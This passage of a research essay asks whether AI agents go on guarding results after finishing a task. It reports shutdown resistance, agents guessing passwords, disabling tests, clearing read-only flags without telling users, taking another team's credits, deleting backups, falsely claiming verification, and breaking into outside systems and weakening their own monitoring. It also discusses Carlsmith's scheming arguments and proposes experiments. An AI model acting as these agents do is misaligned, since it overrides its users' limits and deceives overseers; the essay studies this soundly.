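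Such forecasts are a less precise basis for reward than results. Carlsmith's trainers might be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. A reviewer who scored the coding agent on how likely its tests were to be passing next month would have the same problem. A well-designed program and a permanent lock on the files could get the same score, unless the reviewer looked at how the agent had made the tests likely to keep passing.

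Training on long episodes puts no more pressure on a model to care about what happens after an episode ends than training on short ones does, but Carlsmith thinks it makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it already has much of what it would need to pursue a longer-term goal. Carlsmith also suspects that such a model is more likely to care about the indefinite future than one trained on five-minute episodes, but he calls this a hazy intuition and doesn't know how to justify it.

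Training can also link episodes that the trainers meant to keep separate. Carlsmith describes work by Krueger and colleagues (2020) on a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. The trainers treat each day as its own episode, so an agent maximising its score for the day should take the point. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, did so. But some agents trained with Q-learning learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though their training ignored rewards from later days.

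Suppose a fresh run repairs the tests every hour, and developers train the agent on a series of these runs without resetting the files in between. A lock added in one run would make the next run easier, so some training methods might reinforce adding locks. Resetting the files before each run would stop locks from carrying over.

Training could also favour lasting concern because it raises the score. Suppose a model knows that it is in training and has a short-term goal, such as satisfying its curiosity, that doesn't always earn high reward. If the goal became long-term, the model might start scheming, and so perform well on every task. Training might therefore make the goal long-term. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, but he doubts it because training works by tiny adjustments that each have to improve the score, and a slightly longer horizon may not improve it. He compares the model to a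 man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the man's brain would make him devoted to the distant future.

Trainers can test for lasting concern with an offer like the one about gold coins. Suppose they grade the tests once, at step 20. At step 18, they offer the agent a lock that keeps the tests passing for a year but deducts 0.3 from its score. With two steps left, the lock raises the chance of passing from 0.95² ≈ 0.90 to 1, which adds only about 0.10 to the expected score. An agent that cares only about the grade should decline, but one that wants the tests to pass next month might accept. It would lose about 0.20 on average, so training would make it less likely to accept such offers.

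This would remove the concern itself, and not just the tendency to accept locks, only if the offers were varied and frequent. The offers are most useful before the model understands it is in training. After that, even a model that badly wants the tests to pass next month has a reason to turn down the lock, because accepting it would lead the trainers to change what the model wants.

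## Whether people stop wanting what they have got

People's goals, like a trained model's, aren't written down for them. Philosophers have long argued about whether people stop wanting something once they get it. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates persuades the poet Agathon that people desire only what they lack. He argues that a strong man can't want to be strong, because he already is. Socrates then imagines a healthy man who insists that he wants to be healthy (200a–e). Socrates replies that the man has his present health whether he wants it or not, so he must want to stay healthy in the future, which is something he doesn't yet have.

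Plato's rule therefore allows lasting concern. The healthy man can't want today's health, but he can want tomorrow's, which gives him a reason to exercise and avoid people with fevers. Likewise, a coding agent that wanted only what it lacked could stop wanting its tests to pass now, once they do, and still want them to pass an hour later.

### The death of desire

Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, defends a modern version of the rule, called the "death of desire principle". Under this principle, a desire for something to be the case ends once the person takes it to be the case, for instance by believing or seeing that it is, much as an agent drops an achievement goal. Lauria's example is Sam, who has always wanted to see Niagara Falls. Mary takes him there, and is baffled when he tells her, while looking at the water, that he wants to see Niagara Falls. Sam might want to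 go on seeing the Falls, but in Lauria's view that is a different desire from his original one.

Lauria explains the principle by treating a desire as a way of representing something as what ought to be. If Sam ought to answer a question now, and he answers it, the requirement is gone. On this account, a desire likewise ends once it is satisfied. An older view holds that to desire something is to see it as good. But people can see something as good while they have it, and sometimes seeing it as good depends on having it. For example, nobody can be happy that Mary is on their side without believing that she is. Lauria counts this against the older view, because it leaves unexplained why desires end when they are satisfied. The philosopher Graham Oddie, who thinks that desires are appearances of goodness, rejects the principle instead.

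Some cases are also awkward for the principle, as Lauria admits. Someone who wants to treat other people with respect, and believes that she does, hasn't obviously stopped wanting to. The same goes for any desire whose object is general or has no date. Lauria has defended the principle against such cases elsewhere, but his account of desire can survive without it, because a requirement can also persist while it is being met, as the requirement to respect others does.

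This concession matters a great deal here, because "the tests pass" and "the user is satisfied" have no date in them either. The principle is most convincing when the want was limited from the start, as with seeing Niagara Falls, which most people want to do once.

### One desire that gets and then keeps

On the rival view, a man who recovers from an illness still has the same desire for health that he had when he was sick. It led him to see a doctor then, and it leads him to go to the gym now.

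Aversions are the best evidence that a desire can outlast its satisfaction. A woman who gets migraines wants to be free of pain. On a good day she is free of it and knows it, so the death of desire principle implies that her desire to be free of pain now has ended. Yet she still carries her pills, turns down red wine and is glad at breakfast that her head is clear. It would be strange to say that her desire ends every morning she wakes up well and that a new one begins with each attack. She seems to have a single continuing aversion to pain, which is satisfied most of the time.

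A defender of the principle can answer as Socrates did. The pills and the wine concern pain this evening, and this evening isn't settled. Her gladness at breakfast is contentment with what she has, which is not a desire. But this answer means that no protective action could refute the principle. Nobody can act now to bring about what is already the case, so every protective action concerns a later moment, and a defender can always attribute it to a separate desire about that moment.

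The two views differ about what needs explaining. Suppose a man diets until he reaches his target weight on a Monday. If his desire to reach it ends there, he will go back to his old meals unless he also wants to stay at that weight, and he won't have failed or changed his mind. A further desire would be needed to explain why he watches the scales on Tuesday. If the original desire continues, he will watch the scales without any prompting, and a return to the old meals would need explaining, perhaps by his only ever having wanted to reach the number once.

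Some of this disagreement is about how to count desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys the rival definitions. Under the most widely held one, a desire is a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring the thing about. If preventing a loss counts as bringing the thing about, the dieter's desire continues after Monday, and otherwise it doesn't. Under another definition, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems that one has the thing, and displeasure when it seems that one doesn't. A slim man can have that disposition for years. So two philosophers could agree about everything the dieter does and feels, and still disagree about whether he has one desire, two, or a new one every minute.

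But the part of the dispute that matters for an agent is whether wanting to get something usually brings a readiness to keep it, which isn't a question about counting. A tourist who has spent half an hour at the Falls doesn't mind if fog then covers them, but a father who wanted his daughter's fever to come down still minds if it goes back up an hour later. Reaching a state never logically implies keeping it, and how often the two go together in people is a matter for experiment.

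### What happens to a finished intention

Psychologists have mostly studied this through memory. Denzler et al. (2008), in *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression*, cite an old finding that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. They suggest that ideas related to a goal help people prepare to act, so people may keep these ideas in mind until they reach the goal and then suppress them to move on to something else.

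Jens Förster, Nira Liberman and Tory Higgins tested this in 2005. *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (Möschl, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), a review of 36 studies, describes the set-up. Participants rated pictures in four blocks. The experimenters told some of them to stop and report if they saw a picture of glasses followed by one of scissors, which happened once, in the third block. After each block, participants decided as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. Some of the words were related to glasses ("professor", "read"). Slower responses to these words presumably mean that ideas about glasses come to mind less readily.

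In the first experiment, with 35 people in two groups, those who had just found the pair took an average of 981 milliseconds to respond to words related to glasses and 707 to respond to the rest. The effect size was 1.96, or nearly two standard deviations; psychologists usually call 0.8 large. In a later experiment with about 104 people in three groups, the gap was 66 milliseconds and the effect size 0.63. Another experiment varied how much the goal was worth and how likely people thought they were to reach it. The gap was 124 milliseconds when both were high and 17 when both were low, though each group had only about 15 people. Taken at face value, the more people had wanted to find the pictures, the less the subject stayed in their minds after they found them.

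This result may not show suppression because, as Möschl and colleagues point out, a slow response is ambiguous. People may have suppressed the idea of glasses, or the word "professor" may have slowed them down by reminding them of the task they had just finished. Asking people to name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed can help to separate these explanations, because a word that comes to mind easily slows colour naming and a suppressed one doesn't. When Förster, Liberman and Higgins tried this with 31 people, the two kinds of word differed by only 9 milliseconds after success. In a similar test with 51 people, Cohen, Dixon and Lindsay (2005) found that words for actions people had already carried out slowed responses by 32 milliseconds more than words for actions they had only memorised. This small effect suggests that the ideas were still active.

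The glasses result also has little independent support. Möschl and colleagues list five studies that used related words in this way, and four of them share at least one author with the 2005 paper.

Richard Marsh, Jason Hicks and Martin Bink got a comparable result in 1998 by another method. People memorised two short routines, such as setting a table and clearing a desk, and the experimenters then told them which one they would perform. Words from the routine they had performed came to mind more slowly than words from the other, with moderate effects in groups of 24 to 32 people. In the largest study of this kind, by Suzanna Penningroth (2011), with 191 participants, the difference was 8 milliseconds in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. So it's doubtful that a finished goal comes to mind less readily than things people never intended to do. It's safer to conclude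 that it loses most of the extra readiness to come to mind that it had while it was unfinished.

### When an intention lingers

People sometimes act on intentions they know they have finished. In a typical experiment, participants sort strings of letters into words and non-words, and have to press the Q key whenever one particular word appears. The experimenters then tell them the Q task is over. When the word appears again, some people press Q anyway, and many others hesitate.

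Walser, Fischer and Goschke (2012) measured the hesitation using numbers and symbols. Twelve people who had taken on a new task of the same sort were 126 milliseconds slower when an old symbol reappeared. Twelve who had no new task were 47 milliseconds slower, a delay that could be due to chance in such a small group. Surprise alone doesn't explain such delays, because the experiments also include control symbols that never had a meaning, as *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* describes. Anderson and Einstein (2017) interrupted people to ask what they were thinking about, and found that an old signal often reminded them of the finished task.

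Möschl and colleagues conclude that switching off an intention "does not operate like a light switch". People mostly move on to the next task, but a finished intention can come back, especially if the signal for it is conspicuous, the setting hasn't changed, or the person is tired or distracted. The evidence isn't strong enough to say how often this happens. Most of the studies had 9 to 40 people per condition, and they followed people for minutes, not days.

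Carrying out an intention helps to end it. Bugg and Scullin (2013) found that people who had performed an action several times in response to a signal were later less likely to perform it by mistake than people who never got the chance, or whose task the experimenters had cancelled. This is surprising because practice should strengthen the link between the signal and the action. One explanation is that performing the action leaves a memory to which the mind can attach the information that the task is finished. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, participants had no opportunity to perform the task before the experimenters cancelled it. Some still responded to the signals afterwards, and more did so when a red or blue background made the signals stand out.

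None of this is the same as wanting to keep a result. A person who presses Q again isn't protecting anything. Someone who takes a pill twice because the alarm rang twice has no wish to preserve the state of having taken it, and the second dose may do harm. Lauria uses an imaginary time traveller to argue that a disposition to act can remain after the desire it served has gone, and a mistaken second dose looks like an everyday case. The person who takes it resembles the agent that locks the files only because its plan had one step left.

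The experiments couldn't easily have detected a wish to keep the result. Nobody can undo pressing a key or finding a pair of scissors, so participants had no achieved state to protect. How readily words come to mind is also a poor guide to what people want. In one experiment by Denzler et al., completing an aggressive goal made words about aggression come to mind less readily, but led people to choose pictures with more aggressive content.

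### Goals that outlast a success

A few studies come closer to testing a goal that still needs maintaining after it is reached. *Dynamics of self-control during choice and post-choice consumption quantity* examined people choosing between a healthy snack and an unhealthy one. Among people who weren't restricting what they ate, words about self-control came to mind less readily after they had chosen the healthy snack, and they tended to eat more of it. Among people who habitually restricted their eating, the words came to mind as readily as before. Presumably the healthy choice fulfilled the first group's goal, whereas for dieters it was only part of a continuing effort.

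Temperament may also matter. Hedberg and Higgins (2011) used the pictures of glasses with 132 people who differed in whether they cared more about making gains or staying safe. As time passed after success, words related to the goal came to mind less readily for people who cared about gains and more readily for people who cared about safety. This fits the idea that aversions are the wants that persist after they are satisfied, but it is a single study, and finding a picture of scissors had little to do with anyone's safety.

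People often want to keep things as they are. *The role of comparison processes in maintenance goals* (Ecker, Diel and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about 40% of the personal goals people named were of this kind, such as staying healthy or staying close to a partner. Ecker and colleagues divide goals into progress, which changes the present state; protection, which deals with threats to it; and maintenance, which is routine care when nothing in particular threatens it. Their "maintenance" is narrower than the maintenance goals of agent programming, which also cover protection. They argue that wanting to keep what one has is a motive in its own right, and tested this in five preregistered studies with a total of 2,435 people.

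In one of them, 402 people named something about their health that they wanted either to improve or to maintain. They then read about a neighbour who was healthier than they were and one who was less healthy. The healthier neighbour motivated people who wanted to improve more than the less healthy one did, and the reverse was true for people who wanted to maintain. Reading about the healthier neighbour made people appreciate their own health less (an average rating of 4.0 out of 7, against 5.5), which seems to explain why they wanted less to look after it. In a further study, imagining a healthier version of themselves made people keener to maintain their health than imagining a less healthy version did. A feeling of threat didn't explain this result, which fits the idea that routine care and defence against danger have different sources.

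If the same news has opposite effects on the wish to improve and the wish to maintain, it's hard to see them as one motive. Someone who believes in a single lasting desire could still reply that the desire is the same and only the circumstances differ, much as a thirsty person and a satisfied one react differently to a tap. People are also unsure how to tell maintenance from improvement in their own lives. Ecker and colleagues asked 500 people for two things they did to maintain their health, then asked whether these were really maintenance or improvement. They kept only the 210 who still said maintenance.

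None of these studies followed the same people from trying to get something to having it. The participants named things they already wanted to keep, and the experimenters didn't ask whether they had once worked to get them. A direct test would follow people who set out to get fit, and show them the healthier neighbour both before and after they succeeded. If the neighbour motivated them beforehand and discouraged them afterwards, a motive to stay fit would have replaced the motive to get fit. If they didn't care about either neighbour after succeeding, the desire would have ended.

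### From people to trained models

The same person can work hard for one result and forget it within minutes, yet spend decades looking after another. So goal-directed behaviour does not inherently make every achieved goal last, or make every one lapse.

The human evidence is a poor basis for guessing whether letting go of achieved goals or holding on to them is more common in a language model, because the likely causes don't carry over. If people drop finished goals to make room for others, as Denzler et al. suggest, that depends on having a mind with many goals and limited memory. A coding agent may have only one job, and the instruction it has carried out often stays in the text it is working from. People look after their health partly because they will need it tomorrow, while a model's training may have stopped scoring it once it succeeded. Models learn from human writing and might pick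 up human habits of letting go and holding on, but how far they do is unknown. Carlsmith's comparisons between models and people, such as the man who mostly wants to be with his family, are therefore best read as illustrations of how a goal might respond to training, not as evidence that a model's goals respond as a person's would.

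## How language-model agents behave once a task is done

Researchers have rarely run the obvious test of whether a language model stops working on a finished task, which is to leave it running after it succeeds and watch what it does. Most experiments study agents that are stuck, interrupted or offered a shortcut, so the evidence about finished tasks comes mainly from incidental findings in studies of other questions.

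### Shutdown before and after submitting the answers

The closest thing to a direct test is a control experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), which investigates why models sometimes resist shutdown. The researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to fetch maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that fetching the next one would shut the machine down, so if the model kept fetching problems as instructed, it could never submit its answers.

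In 1,000 runs, the model complied immediately 7% of the time. In the other 93%, it did something else first, often trying to save its work or submit it early. The researchers counted all of these runs as non-compliance, even those in which the model soon complied, so 93% is not the rate of sabotage.

They then moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers, and the model complied in all 1,000 runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 of theirs. The true rate of resistance in this setting is therefore very probably below 0.3% for the first model and probably below 0.6% for o3 and o4-mini.

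One would expect this change from an achievement goal. When the researchers told Gemini in advance to obey any shutdown notice, it still failed to comply at once in 16% of runs. Its reasoning in those runs always mentioned finishing the main task, or at least not losing the answers it had already worked out. Submitting the answers removed both reasons to delay. A wish to survive for its own sake, or to keep rechecking the answers, would have remained after submission, but the models showed no sign of either.

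Part of the contrast may arise because the shutdown notice could look like part of the puzzle while Gemini was still solving it. In a third of the mid-task runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. That possibility gave it less reason to delay once it had submitted its answers and had nothing left to solve.

The control doesn't test whether the models cared about their answers lasting, because shutting down did not put the submitted answers at risk. Wanting the answers to last forever would have given a model no reason to resist shutdown, so a model that wanted this would have shut down as readily as one that had lost all interest in them.

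A model that obeys a shutdown instruction may still have a motive to keep running. When the researchers told Gemini plainly that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even in the middle of the task. It did so again when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. A reader commenting on the write-up objected that a model might see that staying on is useful but give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained by the model reasoning only that this shutdown would stop this task, without a general tendency towards self-preservation. The reader found even this narrow reasoning worrying, since a model that thinks harder will apply it in more and more situations.

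Behaviour after a task is finished helps to distinguish these two views. A model reasoning narrowly about its task has no reason to resist shutdown once it has submitted its answers, but a model with a general tendency to preserve itself still does. Full compliance at that point supports the researcher's account only weakly, because the request to shut down was again an explicit instruction.

### Agents that can't finish

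Reports of agents that won't stop mostly concern tasks they haven't completed. Chen and colleagues gave coding agents repair tasks, blocked their progress, and identified the step at which each agent had enough evidence to know it couldn't continue without outside help. In one run, the agent failed to edit a source folder, found that the folder belonged to the system's administrator, and failed to change the permissions, all within five steps. Of the runs that needed outside help, 98.6% reached this point, on average after seven or eight of the 80 steps allowed. Yet the agents made about 39 more tool calls on average, and 33.5% of the runs used up the whole budget. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, and every such attempt that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

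Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, which came with a message that leaving the task unfinished was acceptable. In matched runs, this cut the share that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The effect depended on the model. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the share fell by 73 percentage points, while OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models never used up the budget with or without the tool.

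These agents were persisting before success, when an agent with an achievement goal and one with an achieve-then-maintain goal would behave the same way. In runs with no fault, or with a temporary fault that cleared when the agent kept retrying, the agents stopped within the 80 steps 98.5% of the time. But submitting the work also ended the run, so an agent that wanted to guard its repair afterwards could not have done so.

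One of their control conditions comes closer to testing whether agents care that a goal state persists. The task describes a bug that is already absent from the code, so the goal state holds from the start, and the right response is to check and report the mismatch. With the handover tool, the share of runs that reached the limit rose by only about one percentage point. This makes sense if the tool works by giving blocked agents a way out, since these agents weren't blocked. But nobody reintroduced the bug to see whether the agent would respond, and the scoring didn't cover whether the agent tried to prevent its return.

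An obstacle can also lead agents to break rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

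The models were more likely to take a shortcut when it would help them finish. They took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open, and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it about 8% of the time if it was useful and about 0.5% of the time if it was useless. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of the 86 runs and confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first.

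Like the blocked repairs, these are mostly cases of an agent that hasn't yet succeeded. Some of the tasks do involve protecting something, though. In one, the agent has to stop a service from slowing down because its budget is running out. With the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits it still needed from another team and described this as protecting the service. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1 took another team's resources to preserve an existing state, which is the kind of behaviour that makes lasting concern worrying. But it had been told to protect the service, so the case doesn't show that an agent would add this aim to a goal that lacked it.

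An instruction to protect something also doesn't reliably lead to shortcuts. In another task, the agent has to preserve a model's training run before a cost control ends it. Three other tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcut cases, so at most 13 of the 240 runs on this task involved a shortcut.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

An agent that guards its result without permission is exceeding its task, so audits of overstepping could reveal this behaviour. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 tests of four coding agents on harmless requests. One request was to tidy a folder containing two junk items, two project files and an old backup that held the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

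Each scenario comes in two versions, identical except that only one states what the user has authorised. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without this statement and in none with it. The sample was small, since the published rate and significance level are what 13 cases in 76 pairs would give. But removing the statement also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every base model that the agents shared.

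This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit an agent's work in the prompt, but the statement covers which actions the agent may take, not when its goal ends. An agent might use only authorised actions and still monitor a result for days. Qu and colleagues also describe agents overstepping by deleting unrelated files, wiping backups and rewriting configuration. These actions expand the task but do not preserve its result.

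*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up benchmark, found overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. The method deliberately spends more runs on the kinds of scenario that most often trigger overstepping, and adds small nudges to the prompt or files, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Besides looking for particular violations, the benchmark flags any file that the agent adds or deletes without a request. A script that an agent left behind to reverse colleagues' edits would therefore count as overstepping, but so would a stray page of notes, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between them. This check could also miss an agent that locks an existing file by changing its permissions, since that adds and deletes nothing.

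In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 recordings of real coding sessions partway through and had one model play the user while another continued as the agent. They steered every session towards each of three situations and repeated this with three models, for 900 audits in total. In the mildest situation, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. The models changed files anyway in 6% to 31% of sessions, and Kimi K3 did so most often. In another situation, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions.

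In the third situation, the agent needs to edit a file but finds that it is read-only. The models got round the restriction in 87% to 94% of sessions. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had set a special flag to keep the file from changing, cleared the flag and made its edit. It then carried on for another sixty messages without restoring the flag or telling the user. A project rule against editing read-only files stopped Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely, but Kimi K3 still got round the restriction in 13 of 100 sessions.

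The agents in these audits remove locks but don't add any. That doesn't show that they never would, since an agent that disregards boundaries to remove a lock in its way might also disregard them to add one after its own work is done. Lim and Neo's audits ran for at most three exchanges after the cut, which left little time for anything to threaten a result.

One session did continue past success. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to a colleague's account and opened a request to merge some code, as the user wanted. The user then objected that the request would appear under the colleague's name and asked whether the model could close it. The model switched to the colleague's account again and closed the request, undoing its own work without resistance. It had no right to use that account either time. This is a single case, and the user who wanted the result undone had also asked for it. A threat to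 the result from a third party would have been a harder test.

### What the companies have reported

AI companies have access to far more of their agents' work than outside researchers do. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI describes several cases from its own staff's use. In one, the model went beyond its task. The user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines, and when it couldn't find them, it deleted things on three others. In another, it misreported its work by writing in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it hadn't.

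In a third case, the model did act to keep something going. A job that tracked objects lost access to its files, so the model searched for stored credentials, copied them to the machine where the job ran, and restarted it. According to OpenAI, the model had no permission to move the credentials. But the user had asked it to keep the pipeline running, so the lasting goal came from the user, and the model's fault was in how it pursued that goal. To learn anything about unrequested concern, we would need to know whether the model would have done the same for a job it had only been told to start.

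OpenAI also tests whether a model promises to keep working or monitoring something after its turn ends, when it has no means of doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol made such promises much less often than its predecessor. Because a model can promise to monitor tests overnight and then do nothing, what it writes is not a reliable sign of concern.

The most serious incidents of 2026 began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic later disclosed similar escapes from its own tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on problems so hard, or even impossible, that the agents cheated. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes a lesson headed "Persistence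 is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that likewise weakened their monitoring while carrying out tasks.

None of these cases shows an agent protecting a result it had already achieved and nobody had asked it to keep. This is weaker evidence against such behavior than it may seem, because nobody was looking for it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, scores each incident for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and what it did to hide this, but not for whether the agent had already finished its task. Successful protection would also be easy to miss. It would appear in the log as an extra check or a changed permission, and if no colleague ran into it, there would be no incident to report.

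Agents also rarely get the opportunity to guard a finished result, because many frameworks end a run when the agent submits its work. The logs from those runs would be identical whether or not the model had a strong tendency to guard results.

### Other reasons an agent stays busy

An agent that carries on after success may be doing so because of a mistake in the program that runs it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, the program calls the model again whenever the model's last reply requested a web search, with no cap on searches and no time limit. Each search adds to the text the model works from. Such an agent could keep searching long after it had found the answer, and this would not be evidence about its goals.

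Other systems have upkeep built in. *Agents in the Large* (2026) proposes a design for agents that serve the same people over long periods. The system tracks files, decisions and constraints that outlast any single task, and turns relevant changes in them into new, limited tasks. If the coding agent's tests broke, such a system might create a task to repair them. It would do so because its designer had decided to monitor the tests, and the model could make the repair with an achievement goal that ended when the tests passed again.

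Models also find things to do when they have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, with a memory they could write to and a program that restarted them after each reply. He told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project and worked on it for the rest of the run. One model invented a variant of an algorithm based on ant colonies, coded it and then looked for bugs. In the other 11 runs, the models mostly investigated or philosophised about their own nature.

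The prompt nearly required this, since it included an instruction to choose what to explore. Still, an agent left running after it succeeds is likely to do something. If it can reach only the files it has just repaired, it will probably act on those, and an observer could easily mistake this for concern about the repair.

### The experiment that is missing

To test for lasting concern directly, an experimenter has to let the agent succeed, keep it running, and then threaten or break the result. The coding agent's tests are a convenient case. The agent makes them pass, and a checker it has good reason to trust confirms this. The user then gives the agent an unrelated job in the same project, such as writing release notes, so that it stays occupied without having to invent its own activity.

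In half of the runs, which measure restoration, a simulated colleague now makes a change that breaks three tests. The agent should discover the failures itself, for instance in the output of a command it needs for the release notes, because a message from the user about them would amount to a request to fix them. In the other half, which measure prevention, nothing breaks, but the agent has a tool that blocks any edit that would make a test fail. The block lasts until someone removes it, and setting it up takes a few of the steps available for the release notes.

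The scoring should record how much each protective action restricts other people, because a simple count would hide important differences. The agent might ignore the failures, mention them, ask what to do, adapt the code to the colleague's change, reverse the change, or stop the colleague from making another. Programmers often add a test to keep a bug from returning, and few people would object if an agent did the same. The agent also needs an easy way to report a problem, since Chen and colleagues found that agents behave very differently when they have one.

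The wording of the goal should vary between runs:

- "Get the tests to pass once. After that, they are no longer your responsibility."
- "Make the tests pass."
- "Make the tests pass, and keep them passing until the release."

The plain instruction is the main test, and the other two help interpret its results. Agents that ignore the failures even when the user asks them to keep the tests passing probably didn't notice them, so their inaction under the plain instruction means little. If agents repair the tests even when the user tells them not to bother, the wording isn't controlling how long the goal lasts. The plain version shouldn't include a list of authorised actions, because Qu and colleagues' results suggest that such a list would suppress most unrequested behaviour, whatever the agent's motive.

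The experiment also needs a state that the agent was never asked to bring about. Suppose the project has a documentation page that displays correctly at the start and that nobody mentions. In some runs, the colleague's change breaks this page but not the tests, and the damage is as easy to notice and repair as broken tests would be. If agents repair the tests in 40% of runs and the page in 35%, most of the test repairs come from a general tendency to fix whatever is broken. If they repair the page in only 5%, the earlier goal makes a large difference.

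That difference could still come from ordinary helpfulness. A request to make the tests pass is good evidence that the user wants them to pass, so an agent may repair them an hour later for the user's sake. An experiment could check this by having the user mention in some runs, after the tests pass, that the team has abandoned this version of the code. An agent with a final concern for the tests would still have a reason to care about them, but an agent acting for the user would not. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a similar comparison by keeping a shortcut permitted but making it useless.

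The table shows roughly what different motives would lead an agent to do under the plain instruction.

| Motive | Requested tests break | Unrequested page breaks | Tests break in abandoned code | Agent can block edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal only | Leaves or reports it | Leaves or reports it | Leaves it | Declines |
| Habit of fixing things | Repairs | Repairs | May repair | Mostly declines |
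| Belief that the user still wants passing tests | Repairs | Leaves or reports it | Leaves it | Depends on what it thinks colleagues need |
| Final concern for the tests | Repairs | Leaves or reports it | Repairs | Accepts if the steps are worth it |

Real agents will probably have a mixture of these motives, so the useful results are differences in rates between conditions. An experimenter needs about 290 runs in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between repairing 30% and 20% of the time. Detecting a difference between blocking edits 5% and 1% of the time takes about the same number. Testing three wordings with every one of a dozen or so combinations of event and control might take ten thousand runs per model, but the main comparisons need only a few thousand. Chen and colleagues analysed 19,371 runs, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

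Further runs could separate the effect of having done the work from the effect of having read the instruction. For example, the tests might already pass when the agent starts, as in the condition with the absent bug, and break later. The agent would then have read the instruction without having done the work. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect the instruction to matter. It identifies a pattern inside models that represents the operation they are about to carry out while they write code. The models rebuild this pattern as they go, rather than forming it once and keeping it, by repeatedly rereading the part of the text that describes the task, tracking their progress, and selecting what remains to be done.

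After an agent completes a task, it can usually still reread the task description, and only the record of progress marks the task as complete. A failing test might therefore make the task look unfinished again. Experimenters could check whether the internal pattern disappears when the tests pass and returns when they break. If it returns for the tests but not for the documentation page, the old instruction has probably started to guide the model again. This wouldn't show that the model cared about the tests in between, since a goal that lapses and restarts could produce the same result. A pattern that persisted while the tests passed and the agent wrote release notes would be better evidence of continuing concern, provided that it predicted whether the agent would later act.

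The experimenter should also repeat the experiment on models that differ only in how their training scored them after success, because grading a model some time after success may well teach different habits than ending the episode at success. The setting should be as realistic as possible, since a model that suspects it is being evaluated may leave the tests alone, or repair them, because it thinks the experimenter wants that. Lim and Neo's method of continuing recorded sessions would help.

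The shopping assistant needs its own version of the test, because people can't be repaired the way code can. A simulated customer buys the laptop the assistant recommended and says she is happy with it. Later, while asking about something else, she mentions that she is about to read reviews of the laptop. For comparison, she sometimes mentions reviews of a camera that she chose without the assistant's help and is equally happy with. In both cases, the reviews contain a fair criticism that the assistant knows about. If the assistant tells her about the flaw in both products, it is putting honesty ahead of her satisfaction. If it is frank about the camera but plays down the laptop's flaw or suggests that she needn't read the reviews, it may be protecting the satisfaction it was asked to produce. It may also be defending its own recommendation, so in some runs a different assistant should recommend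 the laptop.
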